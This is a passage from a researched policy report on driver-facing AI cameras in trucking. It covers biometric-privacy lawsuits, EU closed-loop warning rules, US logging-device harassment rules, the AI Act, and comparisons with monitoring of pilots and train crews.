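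The act's wording supports arguments on both sides. It lists a "scan of hand or face geometry" as a biometric identifier without saying that the scan must identify anyone, but the word "identifier" implies that the scan can do so. According to the law firm Troutman, a judge held in an early ruling in the Lytx litigation that drivers did not have to allege that anyone had used the data to identify them.

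In 2024, a federal appeals court on the West Coast took a narrower view of the Illinois act, BIPA, in *Zellmer v. Meta*. Meta had turned a man's photograph into a "face signature" that could reveal at most his age and gender. The court held that face scans "are not covered by BIPA if they cannot identify a person", as quoted by Kogan, Eisen and colleagues. A year later, Judge Manish Shah let drivers at HMD Trucking proceed with a suit over driver-facing cameras. According to Land Line's *Judge won't toss truckers' lawsuit over driver-facing cameras* (2025), he ruled that a scan must be capable of identifying someone, but that the company need not have used it to identify anyone.

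Courts still disagree about who must be able to identify the person from the scan. Some have said it must be the company that collected the scan. Ferrero argues that anyone's being able to do so is enough, because companies can pass data on to others who can attach a name.

A carrier can use the driver's log-in to link any scan to a name, but it can do the same with a fuel receipt, so the link is weak evidence that the scan itself identifies anyone. A better test would be whether the scan could pick the driver out of the fleet without the log-in. A detailed map of the face might do so, but a record of eyelid closure almost certainly could not.

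Settlements have left this question unresolved for truck cameras. The *Final Approval Order* (2025) for the Lytx settlement said that one of the questions common to all the drivers was whether the company had collected biometric data without consent, but the case ended without a trial. The two sides in HMD's case agreed to dismiss it in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Driver Drops HMD Trucking Privacy Suit Over Face-Scan Collection* (2025).

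Where the analysis happens may also matter. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that phone users lost because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data. A vendor could try a similar defence if its cameras analyse faces inside the cab and send no scans to its servers.

The act also excludes photographs, so a carrier can probably save ordinary video of a driver without a release. It might need one to use software that measures the driver's face, even if the software keeps no video. Legislators were worried about the theft of identifiers that people can't change, and the act does little about drivers' main objection, which is to being watched.

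### The 2024 amendment and the cases in 2026

In February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation of the state's biometric law (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Illinois Biometric Law Applies to Each Scan, Supreme Court Says*, 2023). The legislature amended the law in August 2024 to allow electronic signatures and to let a person recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way.

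The change makes an enormous difference to the sums at stake. Suppose a carrier with 300 drivers, about the size of HMD, negligently scans each driver's face once a shift for 250 shifts:

Before the amendment: 300 × 250 × $1,000 = $75 million

After the amendment: 300 × $1,000 = $300,000

A camera that checks a face every second would have made the first figure absurd.

On 1 April 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the new limit also applies to cases already pending when the law changed (Illinois State Bar Association, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, 2026). Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* puts the limit at $1,000 per person for negligence and up to $5,000 for an intentional violation. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts expected settlements to shrink. But state courts have final authority over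 Illinois law, and Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that the state's appellate courts had not yet ruled on the question.

Railways face some of the largest claims, because thousands of truckers pass through their freight yards. FreightWaves' *Drivers settle class action with Lytx over in-cab surveillance, data gathering* describes BNSF's settlement with truckers. A suit over Union Pacific's fingerprint scans could include more than 22,000 drivers, according to *Judge clears tracks for trucker class action against Union Pacific* (Bilyk, 2026). Even if each driver recovered damages only once, the railway could owe $22 million for negligence or $110 million for recklessness. *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that in October the railway also failed to escape the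 suit under the act's exemption for state contractors.

Camera cases have involved less money. The $3.95 million Samsara dash cam settlement is the second-largest camera settlement in the table (*$3.95M Samsara Dash Cam Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit*). The smallest, Gemini Motor's $40,000 deal, averages $204 per driver before fees (Bloomberg Law, *Gemini Motor’s $40,000 Biometric-Privacy Deal Gets Initial Nod*, 2025). Two Ryder drivers settled only for themselves, so others could still sue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ryder Drivers Agree to Settle Truck Camera Biometric Data Suit* (2025).

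| Defendant | Outcome or latest step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lytx, vendor | $4.25 million settlement approved in July 2025, about $650 to $850 per driver | FreightWaves |
| Samsara, vendor | $3.95 million settlement | *$3.95M Samsara Dash Cam Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit* |
| Lily Transportation, carrier | $132,300 settlement, about $463 per claimant | Claim Depot |
| Gemini, carrier | $40,000 settlement for 196 drivers, initial approval in November 2025 | Bloomberg Law |
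| Ryder, logistics company | Two individual settlements in September 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
| HMD, carrier | Dismissed by agreement in December 2025 | Bloomberg Law |
| BNSF, railway | $75 million settlement in early 2024 | FreightWaves |
| Union Pacific, railway | Class action continuing in October 2026 | Bilyk |

### Agreement through a works council

In Germany, a carrier whose employees have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any device that can monitor employees, even if the employer wants it for another purpose. If talks fail, either side can go to a conciliation committee made up of equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision replaces an agreement, so the employer can introduce cameras without the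 council's consent only if the committee allows it.

A works council can meet the conditions for consent better than a driver alone. It can call in an expert, and since 2021 German law has treated an expert as necessary when the council has to assess AI. It can also refuse on everyone's behalf, so no individual driver has to risk their job by objecting. Withdrawal is harder because, although either side can usually end a works agreement with three months' notice, rules on monitoring stay in force until a new agreement or a committee decision replaces them.

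Collective agreement also doesn't mean that every driver has agreed. Most drivers might accept a camera in return for a bonus, while a woman who fears harassment by the people reviewing the clips is outvoted. A union contract, such as the Teamsters' deal with UPS, can also be approved over some drivers' objections. Many small German carriers have no works council, because one is formed only if employees choose to elect it.

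European data protection authorities doubt that an employee's consent can be valid. In Opinion 2/2017, the Article 29 Working Party, then their advisory body, concluded that employees can almost never freely give, refuse or withdraw consent, because they depend on the employer. Its successor's 2020 guidelines allow exceptions where employees can refuse without bad consequences. Otherwise, the employer needs another legal ground, such as a legal duty or a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. This requirement can protect drivers better than consent, because the employer has to show that it needs the data and that a less intrusive method would not be enough.

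The 2017 opinion applied this test to a transport company whose cab cameras saved video and sound after sudden braking or swerving. It concluded that the company's interest in safety did not outweigh the drivers' privacy, and suggested blocking phones or installing automatic emergency braking instead. These would prevent some crashes, but neither wakes a driver who is falling asleep. A drowsiness alarm that saves no video would be much easier to justify under the test.

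A works council cannot waive drivers' GDPR protections either. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that a collective agreement on employees' data must comply with the GDPR, and that courts can check whether it does.

### Risk to other people on the road

About four out of five people killed in US crashes involving large trucks are outside the truck. A driver can't consent on their behalf to the risk of exhausted driving, and they haven't agreed to it themselves. For the same reason, governments don't let truckers opt out of licensing, limits on driving hours or random drug tests. If a camera would prevent deaths, a driver's refusal should not always be enough to prevent its use.

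The strength of this argument depends on how many crashes the cameras prevent, which nobody has measured well. If each driver covers 100,000 miles a year, the AAA Foundation's low estimate implies that the cameras would prevent one crash for every 117 drivers monitored for a year, and one death for every 25,000. The reduction in crashes makes the cameras look well worth having, but a great many careful drivers would be filmed for each life saved.

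HMD argued in court that the Illinois act would hinder improvements in public safety if drivers refused consent, and that federal law on motor carriers should therefore override the act. Shah replied that the company had not explained how telling drivers about the scans and asking for consent would affect safety, and that the act did not require it to remove cameras. He was right to separate the question of whether a carrier may monitor drivers from whether it should inform them. Even if the public interest justifies monitoring a driver who objects, it gives a carrier no reason to keep that driver uninformed.

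It also matters who decides that the risk is high enough. A carrier gains from cameras through lower claims and evidence for lawsuits, so it is not an impartial judge of what public safety requires. US regulators could require driver-facing cameras but have not. The European Union requires drowsiness warnings in all new trucks and, since July 2026, distraction warnings as well. Drivers cannot refuse these systems, but the law requires the data to stay inside them and be deleted immediately after processing, and it bars third parties from access.

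That is a reasonable model for monitoring without consent when an alarm in the cab provides most of the safety benefit, as it seems to for drowsiness. Reporting a driver to the company needs a further reason, such as immediate danger or repeated phone use despite warnings.

Risk to others doesn't justify monitoring everything that cameras detect. A driver without a seat belt mainly endangers himself, and a parked driver who is eating lunch endangers nobody. A carrier that monitors drivers without their consent should therefore be able to show that each type of alert relates to a danger to others, and how often it is wrong. Drivers should be able to see the clips that count against them and appeal to someone other than the manager who made the decision. Rules on other uses of the data also matter more for these drivers, because they cannot protect themselves by refusing.

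Carriers that cite the danger to other road users to justify watching a tired driver's eyes also have to accept checks on whether the dispatcher's schedule left that driver enough time to sleep.

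## Do limits on the use of the data hold?

Limits on cab data hold best when the device never saves a record or never sends it out of the truck. Legal limits can work, but they usually depend on a driver finding out about a breach and complaining. A carrier's promise is the weakest limit, because the carrier can change it and a court can override it.

| Limit | Who could break it | Who would notice |
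|---|---|---|
| Shutter over the lens | Anyone who opens it | The driver, at once |
| Warning system that sends nothing out | The manufacturer, through its software | An engineer who checked what data left the truck |
| Recording switched off in the settings | The carrier or the vendor | A driver called in about an event, or a union with a right to inspect |
| Legal ban on a particular use | The carrier or the vendor | Usually a driver, who then has to complain |
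| Company policy | The carrier, or a court that orders it to hand over footage | The driver, often only after someone has used the clip |

### Warnings that stay in the truck

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), known as the General Safety Regulation, limits the use of driver data through vehicle design. It requires new cars, vans, trucks and buses to have drowsiness and distraction warnings. Both must work in a closed loop, meaning that the data stay inside the system that produces the warning. The system may keep only what it needs for that purpose, must delete the data immediately after processing, and may never make them available to third parties.

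The drowsiness warning became compulsory for new truck models on 6 July 2022 and for all new trucks on 7 July 2024. The distraction warning followed on 7 July 2024 for new models and 7 July 2026 for all new trucks.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set out how the distraction warning must work. The system tracks where the driver is looking and warns a driver who looks too long at the area more than 30 degrees below eye level, which includes the lap and much of the dashboard. At 50 km/h or more, the warning must come within 3.5 seconds, or five seconds in difficult conditions. At 80 km/h, a truck covers about 78 metres in 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the basic limit is six seconds.

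The system may use a camera but may not identify the driver. Depending on the model, the driver can switch off the warning or the whole system, but it turns back on when the vehicle next starts.

A driver has no easy way to tell whether the system really keeps its data in a closed loop. Authorities approve each model before it goes on sale, and inspectors at later roadworthiness tests must be able to verify that the system works and that its software is intact. These checks could expose tampering, but the Commission's list of features to verify does not mention data leaving the vehicle.

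### The argument in July 2026

The wider duty drew criticism as soon as it took effect. Legal Insurrection, a partisan American blog, said the EU had crossed a "privacy-related red line". The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (2026) called the cabin camera the most contentious part of the new rules, and reported that safety researchers favoured it while privacy advocates were wary. The law requires a warning but does not mandate a camera. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) describes the requirements as technology-neutral, though a camera is the obvious way to follow a driver's gaze.

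Much of the coverage was about cars. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), for example, announced the change for cars and vans but did not mention trucks, so some truck drivers may not know that the closed-loop rule protects them.

The more serious criticism, made by Ismail (2026) in *In-Car Cameras Are Now Required in Europe. US Isn't Far Behind*, was that demanding a closed loop is very different from enforcing one. He cited a 2024 *New York Times* investigation that found General Motors, Honda and other carmakers had shared data on people's driving with brokers. Some of it reached insurers, who used it to raise premiums. One owner told the newspaper that he learned of the sharing only when he asked a broker for his file after his premium rose by 21%.

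This case shows that a manufacturer can pass on driving data for years before customers notice. It doesn't show that a closed-loop rule like the EU's fails, because the data came from connected-car services, which the EU rule doesn't cover.

The same camera can also serve more than one function. According to the owner's manual for Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*, cabin images do not leave the car by default, but the owner can turn on data sharing. In a private car, the person who controls that setting is usually the one on camera. If a truck had a similar setting, the carrier, as the truck's owner, might control the setting rather than the driver.

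The systems will probably also infer more about drivers. The Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027, including some on repeated short glances and mental distraction. A record of when a driver's mind wandered would be more sensitive than a record of when they looked down, so the closed loop will matter more.

The regulation treats crash data differently. New truck models have needed an event data recorder since 7 January 2026, and all new trucks will need one from 7 January 2029. The recorder stores speed, braking and similar measurements from just before, during and after a collision, and the driver can't turn it off. But the record must be anonymous and must not identify the vehicle or its owner, and national authorities may use it only for accident research and analysis. The recorder is therefore of little use to a carrier that wants to discipline a driver.

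### The carrier's own camera

A carrier can fix its own AI camera to the windscreen of a truck that already has a closed-loop warning, and the closed-loop rule almost certainly doesn't apply to the added camera. The regulation places its duties on manufacturers, who must get new vehicles approved, and the closed-loop requirement covers the warning systems that those vehicles must have. The regulation provides for separate approval of some add-on devices, such as speed assistance and reversing detection, but not for drowsiness and distraction warnings.

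As a result, one camera in the cab may be forbidden to share anything with the carrier while another a few centimetres away sends clips to a supervisor. The GDPR still applies to the second camera. It requires a company to state why it is collecting personal data and forbids reusing them for an incompatible purpose. But deciding whether a new use is compatible takes judgement, and the carrier decides first.

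Carriers also have a practical reason to add a camera. The compulsory warning is designed to detect when a driver looks down for a long time, so it may miss a driver holding a phone up near the windscreen. It isn't required to detect an unfastened seat belt or a truck following too closely.

Enforcement of the GDPR can be effective, but it tends to come late. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined a haulage company €50,000 for the way it had tracked about 50 drivers by GPS. The labour inspectorate had authorised the system on conditions that the company didn't follow. The case began with a complaint from a former employee, who risked less by complaining than a current employee would have.

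### A logging-device rule without protection from harassment

US law on cab data is mostly about logging devices. In 2010 the federal trucking regulator, FMCSA, issued a rule for carriers that broke the limits on driving hours. If one review found violations in more than 10% of a carrier's records, the carrier would have to put electronic recorders in all its trucks for two years. Three drivers and OOIDA, the owner-operators' association, challenged the rule before it took effect.

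They won in August 2011. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2011), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit struck down the whole rule on one ground. Congress had required any such regulation to ensure that carriers did not use the devices to harass drivers. FMCSA had addressed this in a single sentence saying it had taken the statute's requirements into account.

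The judges rejected the agency's argument that its study of privacy also covered harassment, because the two are different problems. Drivers and the Teamsters had told the agency that carriers could see a truck's status in real time and use it to push a tired driver to keep going. A privacy rule could keep outsiders from seeing those data without stopping a dispatcher from using them to pressure the driver.

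The agency also gave conflicting accounts of what the recorders were for. It had written that it wanted them to monitor safety, "not workplace productivity", but its lawyer told the court that carriers would use them only to monitor productivity. The statute at the time expressly allowed that use, so the judges wanted to know where the agency drew the line between managing drivers and harassing them.

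### Why the second rule survived

Congress ordered a new rule in 2012, this time for most long-haul trucks. Before finishing it in December 2015, FMCSA surveyed drivers and carriers about harassment and held public listening sessions. OOIDA sued again, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the rule in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016). The law firm Holland & Knight (2017) reported that on 12 June 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which made the decision final.

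The new rule had several protections that the first one lacked:

- It banned harassment, defined the term and gave drivers a way to file complaints.
- Devices needed a mute button or volume control, because drivers feared that carriers would use them to interrupt their sleep.
- Devices had to resist tampering and keep the original record even after someone edited it.
- While the truck was moving, the device had to record its location only once an hour and to within about a mile.

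The last two limits are part of the design, so they don't depend on a dispatcher's restraint. But they apply only to the official log, and a carrier can still use telematics to follow the same truck minute by minute.

The ban on harassment applies only when a carrier uses information from the logging device in a way that it knows, or should know, will lead a driver to exceed the hours limits or drive while impaired. OOIDA objected that this left out most harassment. The judges replied that the agency needed objective criteria and that OOIDA had not identified a case the definition would miss. The definition already covered OOIDA's one example, pressure to drive in dangerous weather.

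But a manager who messages a rested driver ten times a day to ask why the truck has stopped doesn't break this rule unless the pressure leads to unsafe or illegal driving. The definition also covers only the logging device and technology inseparable from it, which excludes a separate camera. The court had deferred to the agency's reading of an unclear law, as judges then had to do. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 but said it was not reopening earlier cases that had relied on it.

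The 2016 decision's one remark about video came in response to OOIDA's additional argument that the devices should record every change in a driver's status without any input from the driver. The judges thought this might require constant video or sensors on the body, which they called "breathtakingly invasive", and gave this as a reason Congress could not have meant to require it. They did not rule on whether a carrier may choose to install a camera, and the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches generally restrains the government, not private employers.

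The law lets government inspectors use the logs only to check compliance with the hours rules, and FMCSA doesn't keep the data. Carriers do, and they must protect drivers' privacy in line with "sound business practices", which is much vaguer than the limit on inspectors.

### Emotions, fatigue and scores under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

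Drowsiness alarms don't need the exception. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the act's definition of emotion excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and specifically excludes systems that detect fatigue in professional drivers to prevent accidents. The Commission's guidelines also exclude systems that infer fatigue to alert the driver, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025).

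Tracking a driver's gaze probably falls outside the ban too, because it measures where someone is looking and not how they feel. The ban could apply to a camera that scored drivers for anger or boredom. A carrier might say that angry drivers crash more often, but it would have to show that it used the system for safety. That would be very hard to argue if the same score also affected drivers' bonuses.

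Most of the act's protection for drivers comes from its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. Software that turns camera events into a driver's score fits that description closely, while an alarm that sends no reports to anyone probably doesn't. Vendors of high-risk systems will have to manage risks and meet accuracy standards, and their customers will have to tell workers about the system before using it and assign trained people to oversee it.

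None of those duties apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the postponed parts as sections 1 to 3 of the act's chapter on high-risk systems, so the delay covers employers' duties as well as vendors'. Until December 2027, drivers in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment law.

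### State rules in the United States

Most state rules on workplace monitoring require employers to tell workers about it but put few limits on how employers use the data. New York and Delaware, for example, require notice when an employer monitors phone calls, email or internet use. The Illinois biometric law goes further for face scans but does not cover ordinary video.

In 2025 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October because he thought its notice requirements were too broad.

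California's privacy regulator has adopted narrower rules. Companies that use software to make important decisions about workers, such as those on pay and dismissal, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify workers, explain how the software reached a decision and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. But the rules apply only if the software replaces or largely replaces human judgement. A carrier whose managers actually review each case can avoid them, which is reasonable if the managers watch the clips but not if they just approve the score. Many small carriers are also too small to be covered by the state's privacy law.

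An older section of California's vehicle code, written specifically for cab cameras, allows event recorders on the windscreen only if they store no more than 30 seconds before and after a trigger. If an employed driver asks for an unedited copy, the employer must provide it free within five days. The law doesn't restrict how the carrier uses the clip, but it lets the driver see the evidence, which the Amazon drivers who disputed their events often could not do.

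### Promises and lawsuits

A carrier's promise to use clips only for coaching does not bind a person injured in a crash, who never agreed to it. In a US lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers can demand any relevant material that the carrier possesses or controls, if the request is proportionate to the case. That can include clips stored on the vendor's servers. A judge can restrict who sees the footage, but a company's privacy policy is not normally a reason to withhold it.

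The carrier can't solve the problem by deleting the footage after a serious crash, because it must preserve relevant evidence once it has reason to expect a lawsuit. If it fails to take reasonable steps and the evidence is permanently lost, a federal judge can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. If the carrier meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the carrier. In *Barry v. Big M Transportation* (2017), a trucking company failed to preserve data from the truck's engine computer. The federal court in Alabama found that the company had not intended to deprive the other side of the data, but decided that the jury should hear about the loss.

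A short deletion schedule still protects drivers when nothing has happened to suggest a lawsuit. If a carrier routinely deletes clips after 14 days, it will have little left to hand over a year later. The schedule has to be genuine, and staff have to suspend it after a crash. A closed-loop system avoids most of these problems because there is no clip to demand.

### How safety data spread to other uses

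Data collected for safety have already been used for discipline and productivity. UPS drivers reported this happening with telematics data and later with data from in-cab sensors, though UPS said the sensor alerts went only to the driver. Amazon used camera events in bonus ratings, but this did not break a promise, because Amazon had disclosed in its policy from the start that it could use footage for employment decisions.

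Levy describes how easily a dispatcher can go from tracking a truck to pressuring its driver. In one exchange she reproduces, a company repeatedly messaged a resting driver to ask when he would get moving. He replied that he couldn't talk and sleep at the same time. The carrier needed no new data to do this, because it could already see that the truck was parked.

Vendors have their own reason to keep footage, since they need examples of real driving to train and test their software. The privacy risk comes partly from the people who label the images. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private images from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Some of them labelled images to train the company's driving software. Tesla had told customers that its camera recordings remained anonymous, but several former employees said the software they used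 at work could show where a recording was made.

Tesla's customers were private motorists, and there is no similarly well-documented case involving a truck-camera vendor. The clause on outside providers in Amazon's consent form might be broad enough to cover training AI models, but nobody has shown that a provider used it that way. A carrier's contract with its vendor could specify whether the vendor may train on the clips, who may label them, and what happens to them when the carrier changes vendors. The driver usually isn't a party to that contract, so he or she would have trouble discovering a breach and even more trouble challenging it.

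### What a closed loop gives up

A closed loop prevents these uses by keeping the data from supervisors, but supervisors seem to be responsible for part of the safety benefit. Bell and colleagues found a clear improvement with coaching but not with lights alone. At the Australian freight company, the alarm alone cut fatigue events, but they fell much further once dispatchers also received reports.

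The study recorded 17.9 confirmed events per 1,000 hours of driving with the alarm alone and 1.3 with reports to dispatchers. At those rates, a fleet of 100 trucks that each run ten hours a day would have about 18 events a day with the alarm alone and about one with the reports. The study had no control group, so the true gap could be smaller, but even half the recorded gap would be about eight events a day in which a driver's eyes were closed.

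A carrier could share some of the data without sharing all of it. When a driver is drowsy, the system could send the dispatcher a message that the driver needs to stop, without video, and delete it after the trip unless there was a crash. That would be enough for the dispatcher to act. A carrier that received the message and told the driver to keep going would also be in a difficult position, because federal rules already forbid carriers to require drivers to continue when they are too tired to drive safely.

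Limiting the data is harder for phone use because coaching depends on a record of what happened. Sending only a count of events would be more private than sending clips, but the driver could not prove that the system had mistaken a sandwich for a phone. Deleting all the video immediately can therefore leave a driver worse off if the carrier still receives a score.

One solution is to let the driver hold the clip for a week or two. The carrier would see that an event had occurred, and the driver could release the video to dispute it or discuss it with a coach. If the driver chose not to, the event could still lead to a conversation but not to a penalty. Some drivers would hide real phone use this way, so the carrier would lose some of the benefit of coaching. It could limit that loss by requiring the clip after a crash or several events in a month, as long as drivers knew the threshold in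 advance and the software, not a manager, controlled when the clip was released.

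## Do the findings carry over to other kinds of work?

The findings from trucking apply best to jobs where a mistake can kill someone and the employer can count the mistakes. US airline pilots accept detailed monitoring of their flying, largely because their unions helped design it and usually control access to the pilots' names. They still oppose cameras in the cockpit. Across occupations, monitoring has made workers slightly more stressed and has not improved their performance on average.

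### Flight data without the pilot's name

US airlines can choose to run a Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programme, which analyses data from ordinary flights to find problems before they cause an accident. A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed, bank angle and rate of descent, sometimes more than 2,000 of them. Software on the ground flags readings outside set limits, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach.

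The Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) recommends that software first hide anything that could identify the crew, and that a team from the airline and its pilots then check whether each event was real. For example, an aircraft that seems to have strayed from its approach path may only have been switching to a parallel runway.

One person, the gatekeeper, can look up who was flying, and only for a limited time. The pilots' union typically appoints an airline captain to the role. Nobody may contact a pilot about an event without the gatekeeper's agreement, and normally the gatekeeper is the one who contacts the pilot. An airline might count the flights that bank more than 45 degrees but ask the gatekeeper to speak to the crew only when the angle reaches 60. The equivalent in a truck fleet would be a working driver, chosen by colleagues, who decided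 whether anyone could find out which driver was involved in an event.

Under its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also will not use data from an approved programme to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines and pilots' associations had said they would stop taking part without this protection. In return, an airline must give the FAA summary data, and the FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline fails to correct a safety problem that the data reveal.

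That rule restricts the government, not the employer. How far an airline can discipline a pilot over the data depends mainly on its agreement with the pilots' union, so the same programme could protect pilots much less at an airline without such an agreement.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this arrangement took about ten years of discussion and rule-making with airlines and unions before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its 2004 guidance. It has lasted. The FAA's *Supporting Statement A* reports that 57 operators had programmes in 2026 and four more were awaiting approval. Jangelis (2026), writing for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents more than 80,000 pilots, supported FOQA and said that the plan each airline submits for approval "helps build pilot trust".

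### Does FOQA prevent accidents?

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), the routine analysis of airline flight data, probably prevents some accidents, but the evidence is indirect. A demonstration programme that began in 1995 found that the data could improve training and procedures, but this does not show that accidents fell. The FAA wrote in 2004 that wide use of FOQA "could have significant potential" to reduce accident rates, and it still used that phrase in 2026.

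A trial could hardly settle the matter, because airliners crash so rarely. Suppose that there is one fatal accident per ten million flights, which is roughly a year of flying for US airlines. With the formula used earlier for truck crashes, the number of flights needed to detect a 20% fall is:

7.85 × (0.1 + 0.08) ÷ 0.02² = about 3,500 million flights per group

At ten million flights a year, that is 350 years of flying for each group. Airlines therefore have even less proof from accident counts than trucking companies do. They do have a system that pilots are willing to work with, but this is evidence of acceptance more than safety.

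FOQA also has a different purpose from a driver-facing camera. The FAA's guidance says that data from many flights have proved more useful than the details of one flight for finding the causes of systemic problems. If every type of aircraft descends too fast at a particular airport, the cause may be the approach procedure or air traffic control, and an airline can investigate that without knowing any pilot's name. A trucking company could do the same with telematics. Hard braking by dozens of drivers at one motorway exit, or late-night driving on one customer's route, suggests a problem with the road or the schedule.

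Hiding names works less well when the danger lies with one person. A dispatcher has to know which truck to call to reach a drowsy driver, and has to call immediately, whereas airlines in 2004 might retrieve their recordings only every 3 to 20 days. Anonymity also protects drivers little at a carrier with six trucks, where everyone knows who drove which route on a given day.

### Why the same pilots oppose cameras

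In 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require crash-protected cameras in airliner cockpits by 2005. The Air Current reports that the board's chairman listed five investigations that video would have helped. One was the investigation of EgyptAir Flight 990, in which investigators had no direct evidence of what had happened in the cockpit.

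The pilots' main objection to cameras comes from experience with sound recordings. When they accepted cockpit voice recorders in the 1960s, they understood that only accident investigators would use the tapes. HeraldNet's *Pilots fight cockpit cameras* reports that in 1989 a news programme played the tape from Delta Flight 1141, which had crashed on take-off at Dallas-Fort Worth. In *Airborne Image Recorders* (2021), the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, lists four more accidents in which recordings were misused, including the Germanwings crash. It remains "strongly opposed" to cameras until someone finds an effective way to prevent such misuse.

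Pilots are not the only ones reluctant to have cameras in the cockpit. In August 2025 a committee advising the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with members from airlines, manufacturers and unions, declined to support requiring them in airliners. ALPA and the airlines' trade association each supplied a co-chair, according to the committee's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Interim Report* (FAA, 2025). Its *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (FAA, 2025) warns that images are easy to misread without other evidence, and that people can do worse at complex tasks when watched. Yet the committee favoured cockpit cameras in helicopters that carry paying passengers on charter and similar flights. Many light helicopters have no flight data recorder, so video would add much more there than in an airliner that already records voices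 and hundreds of measurements.

Canada's accident investigators asked for cockpit cameras in 2003, after a Swissair crash that killed 229 people, and closed the file in March 2026. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2026), no major aviation authority had made the cameras compulsory on airliners. The board still thought cameras would help investigators, but it considered the remaining risk low because other recordings were available.

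The pilots' case against cockpit cameras applies only partly to truck drivers. The leaked tapes are good evidence that recordings get used for purposes other than the original one, even when international rules protect them. But a cockpit camera would mostly help to explain an accident afterwards, while a truck camera can wake the driver before one happens, which a pilot usually has a colleague in the next seat to do.

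### Cameras facing train crews

In 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been texting. The crash was a strong argument for cameras in locomotive cabs, and the NTSB went on to recommend them.

Congress ordered cameras for passenger trains in 2015, and the Federal Railroad Administration issued the requirement eight years later in *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023). Each lead locomotive in intercity or commuter service must have cameras facing the crew and the track within four years of the rule's publication, by October 2027 (Department of Transportation, 2023). The cameras must record while the locomotive is moving and keep the video in memory that can survive a crash (Worrell, *FRA*, 2023). The memory must hold at least the last 12 hours (RailMarket, *FRA requires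 cameras on passenger trains*). Nobody may disable or tamper with the equipment, so a crew member who covered the lens with a sticker would be breaking federal law.

Freight railways have no such duty, but the Federal Railroad Administration (2023) notes that they have widely installed cameras by choice. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was "deeply disappointed" that freight railways were left out and also wanted sound recording, according to NTSB's *FRA's Final Rule on Locomotive Recording Devices Is Inadequate* (2023). She objected in particular to the regulator's view that the cost could outweigh the safety benefits. A mandate would add little where railways already have cameras, though it could set common standards for them. Freight railways have no standard for how much video they must keep after an accident, according to RailMarket.

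The 2015 law lets passenger railways use the video to investigate accidents, document crimes and check that crews follow safety rules. It forbids using a recording to retaliate against an employee, and the regulator may not publish cab recordings from accidents it investigates. A passenger railway that uses the video for routine crew tests must pick the crews at random, which makes it harder for a manager to search for faults by an employee who has complained.

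The main unions for train crews, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen and SMART-TD, objected that the cameras invade privacy, that railways would use them for discipline, and that a recording explains a crash without preventing it. They were right about discipline, because a ban on retaliation doesn't protect an engineer whom the video shows texting, and few passengers would want it to. The third objection is only partly right, because an engineer who expects someone to check the video may leave the phone in a bag. But the rule requires a recorder, not an alarm, so it relies on deterrence, and nobody has measured well how large that effect is.

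Railways also have an alternative to filming crews that truckers mostly lack. After Chatsworth, Congress required positive train control, a system that brakes a train automatically if the crew is about to pass a red signal. It would probably have stopped the Chatsworth train. The more danger such a system removes, the weaker the safety case for watching the crew.

### Monitoring in other jobs

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring in many kinds of work, including call centres, offices and laboratory tasks. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) pooled such studies, covering 94 samples and about 23,000 people. The pooled results showed no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring was associated with higher stress, whatever its form, though workers had better attitudes where employers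 monitored more openly and less invasively.
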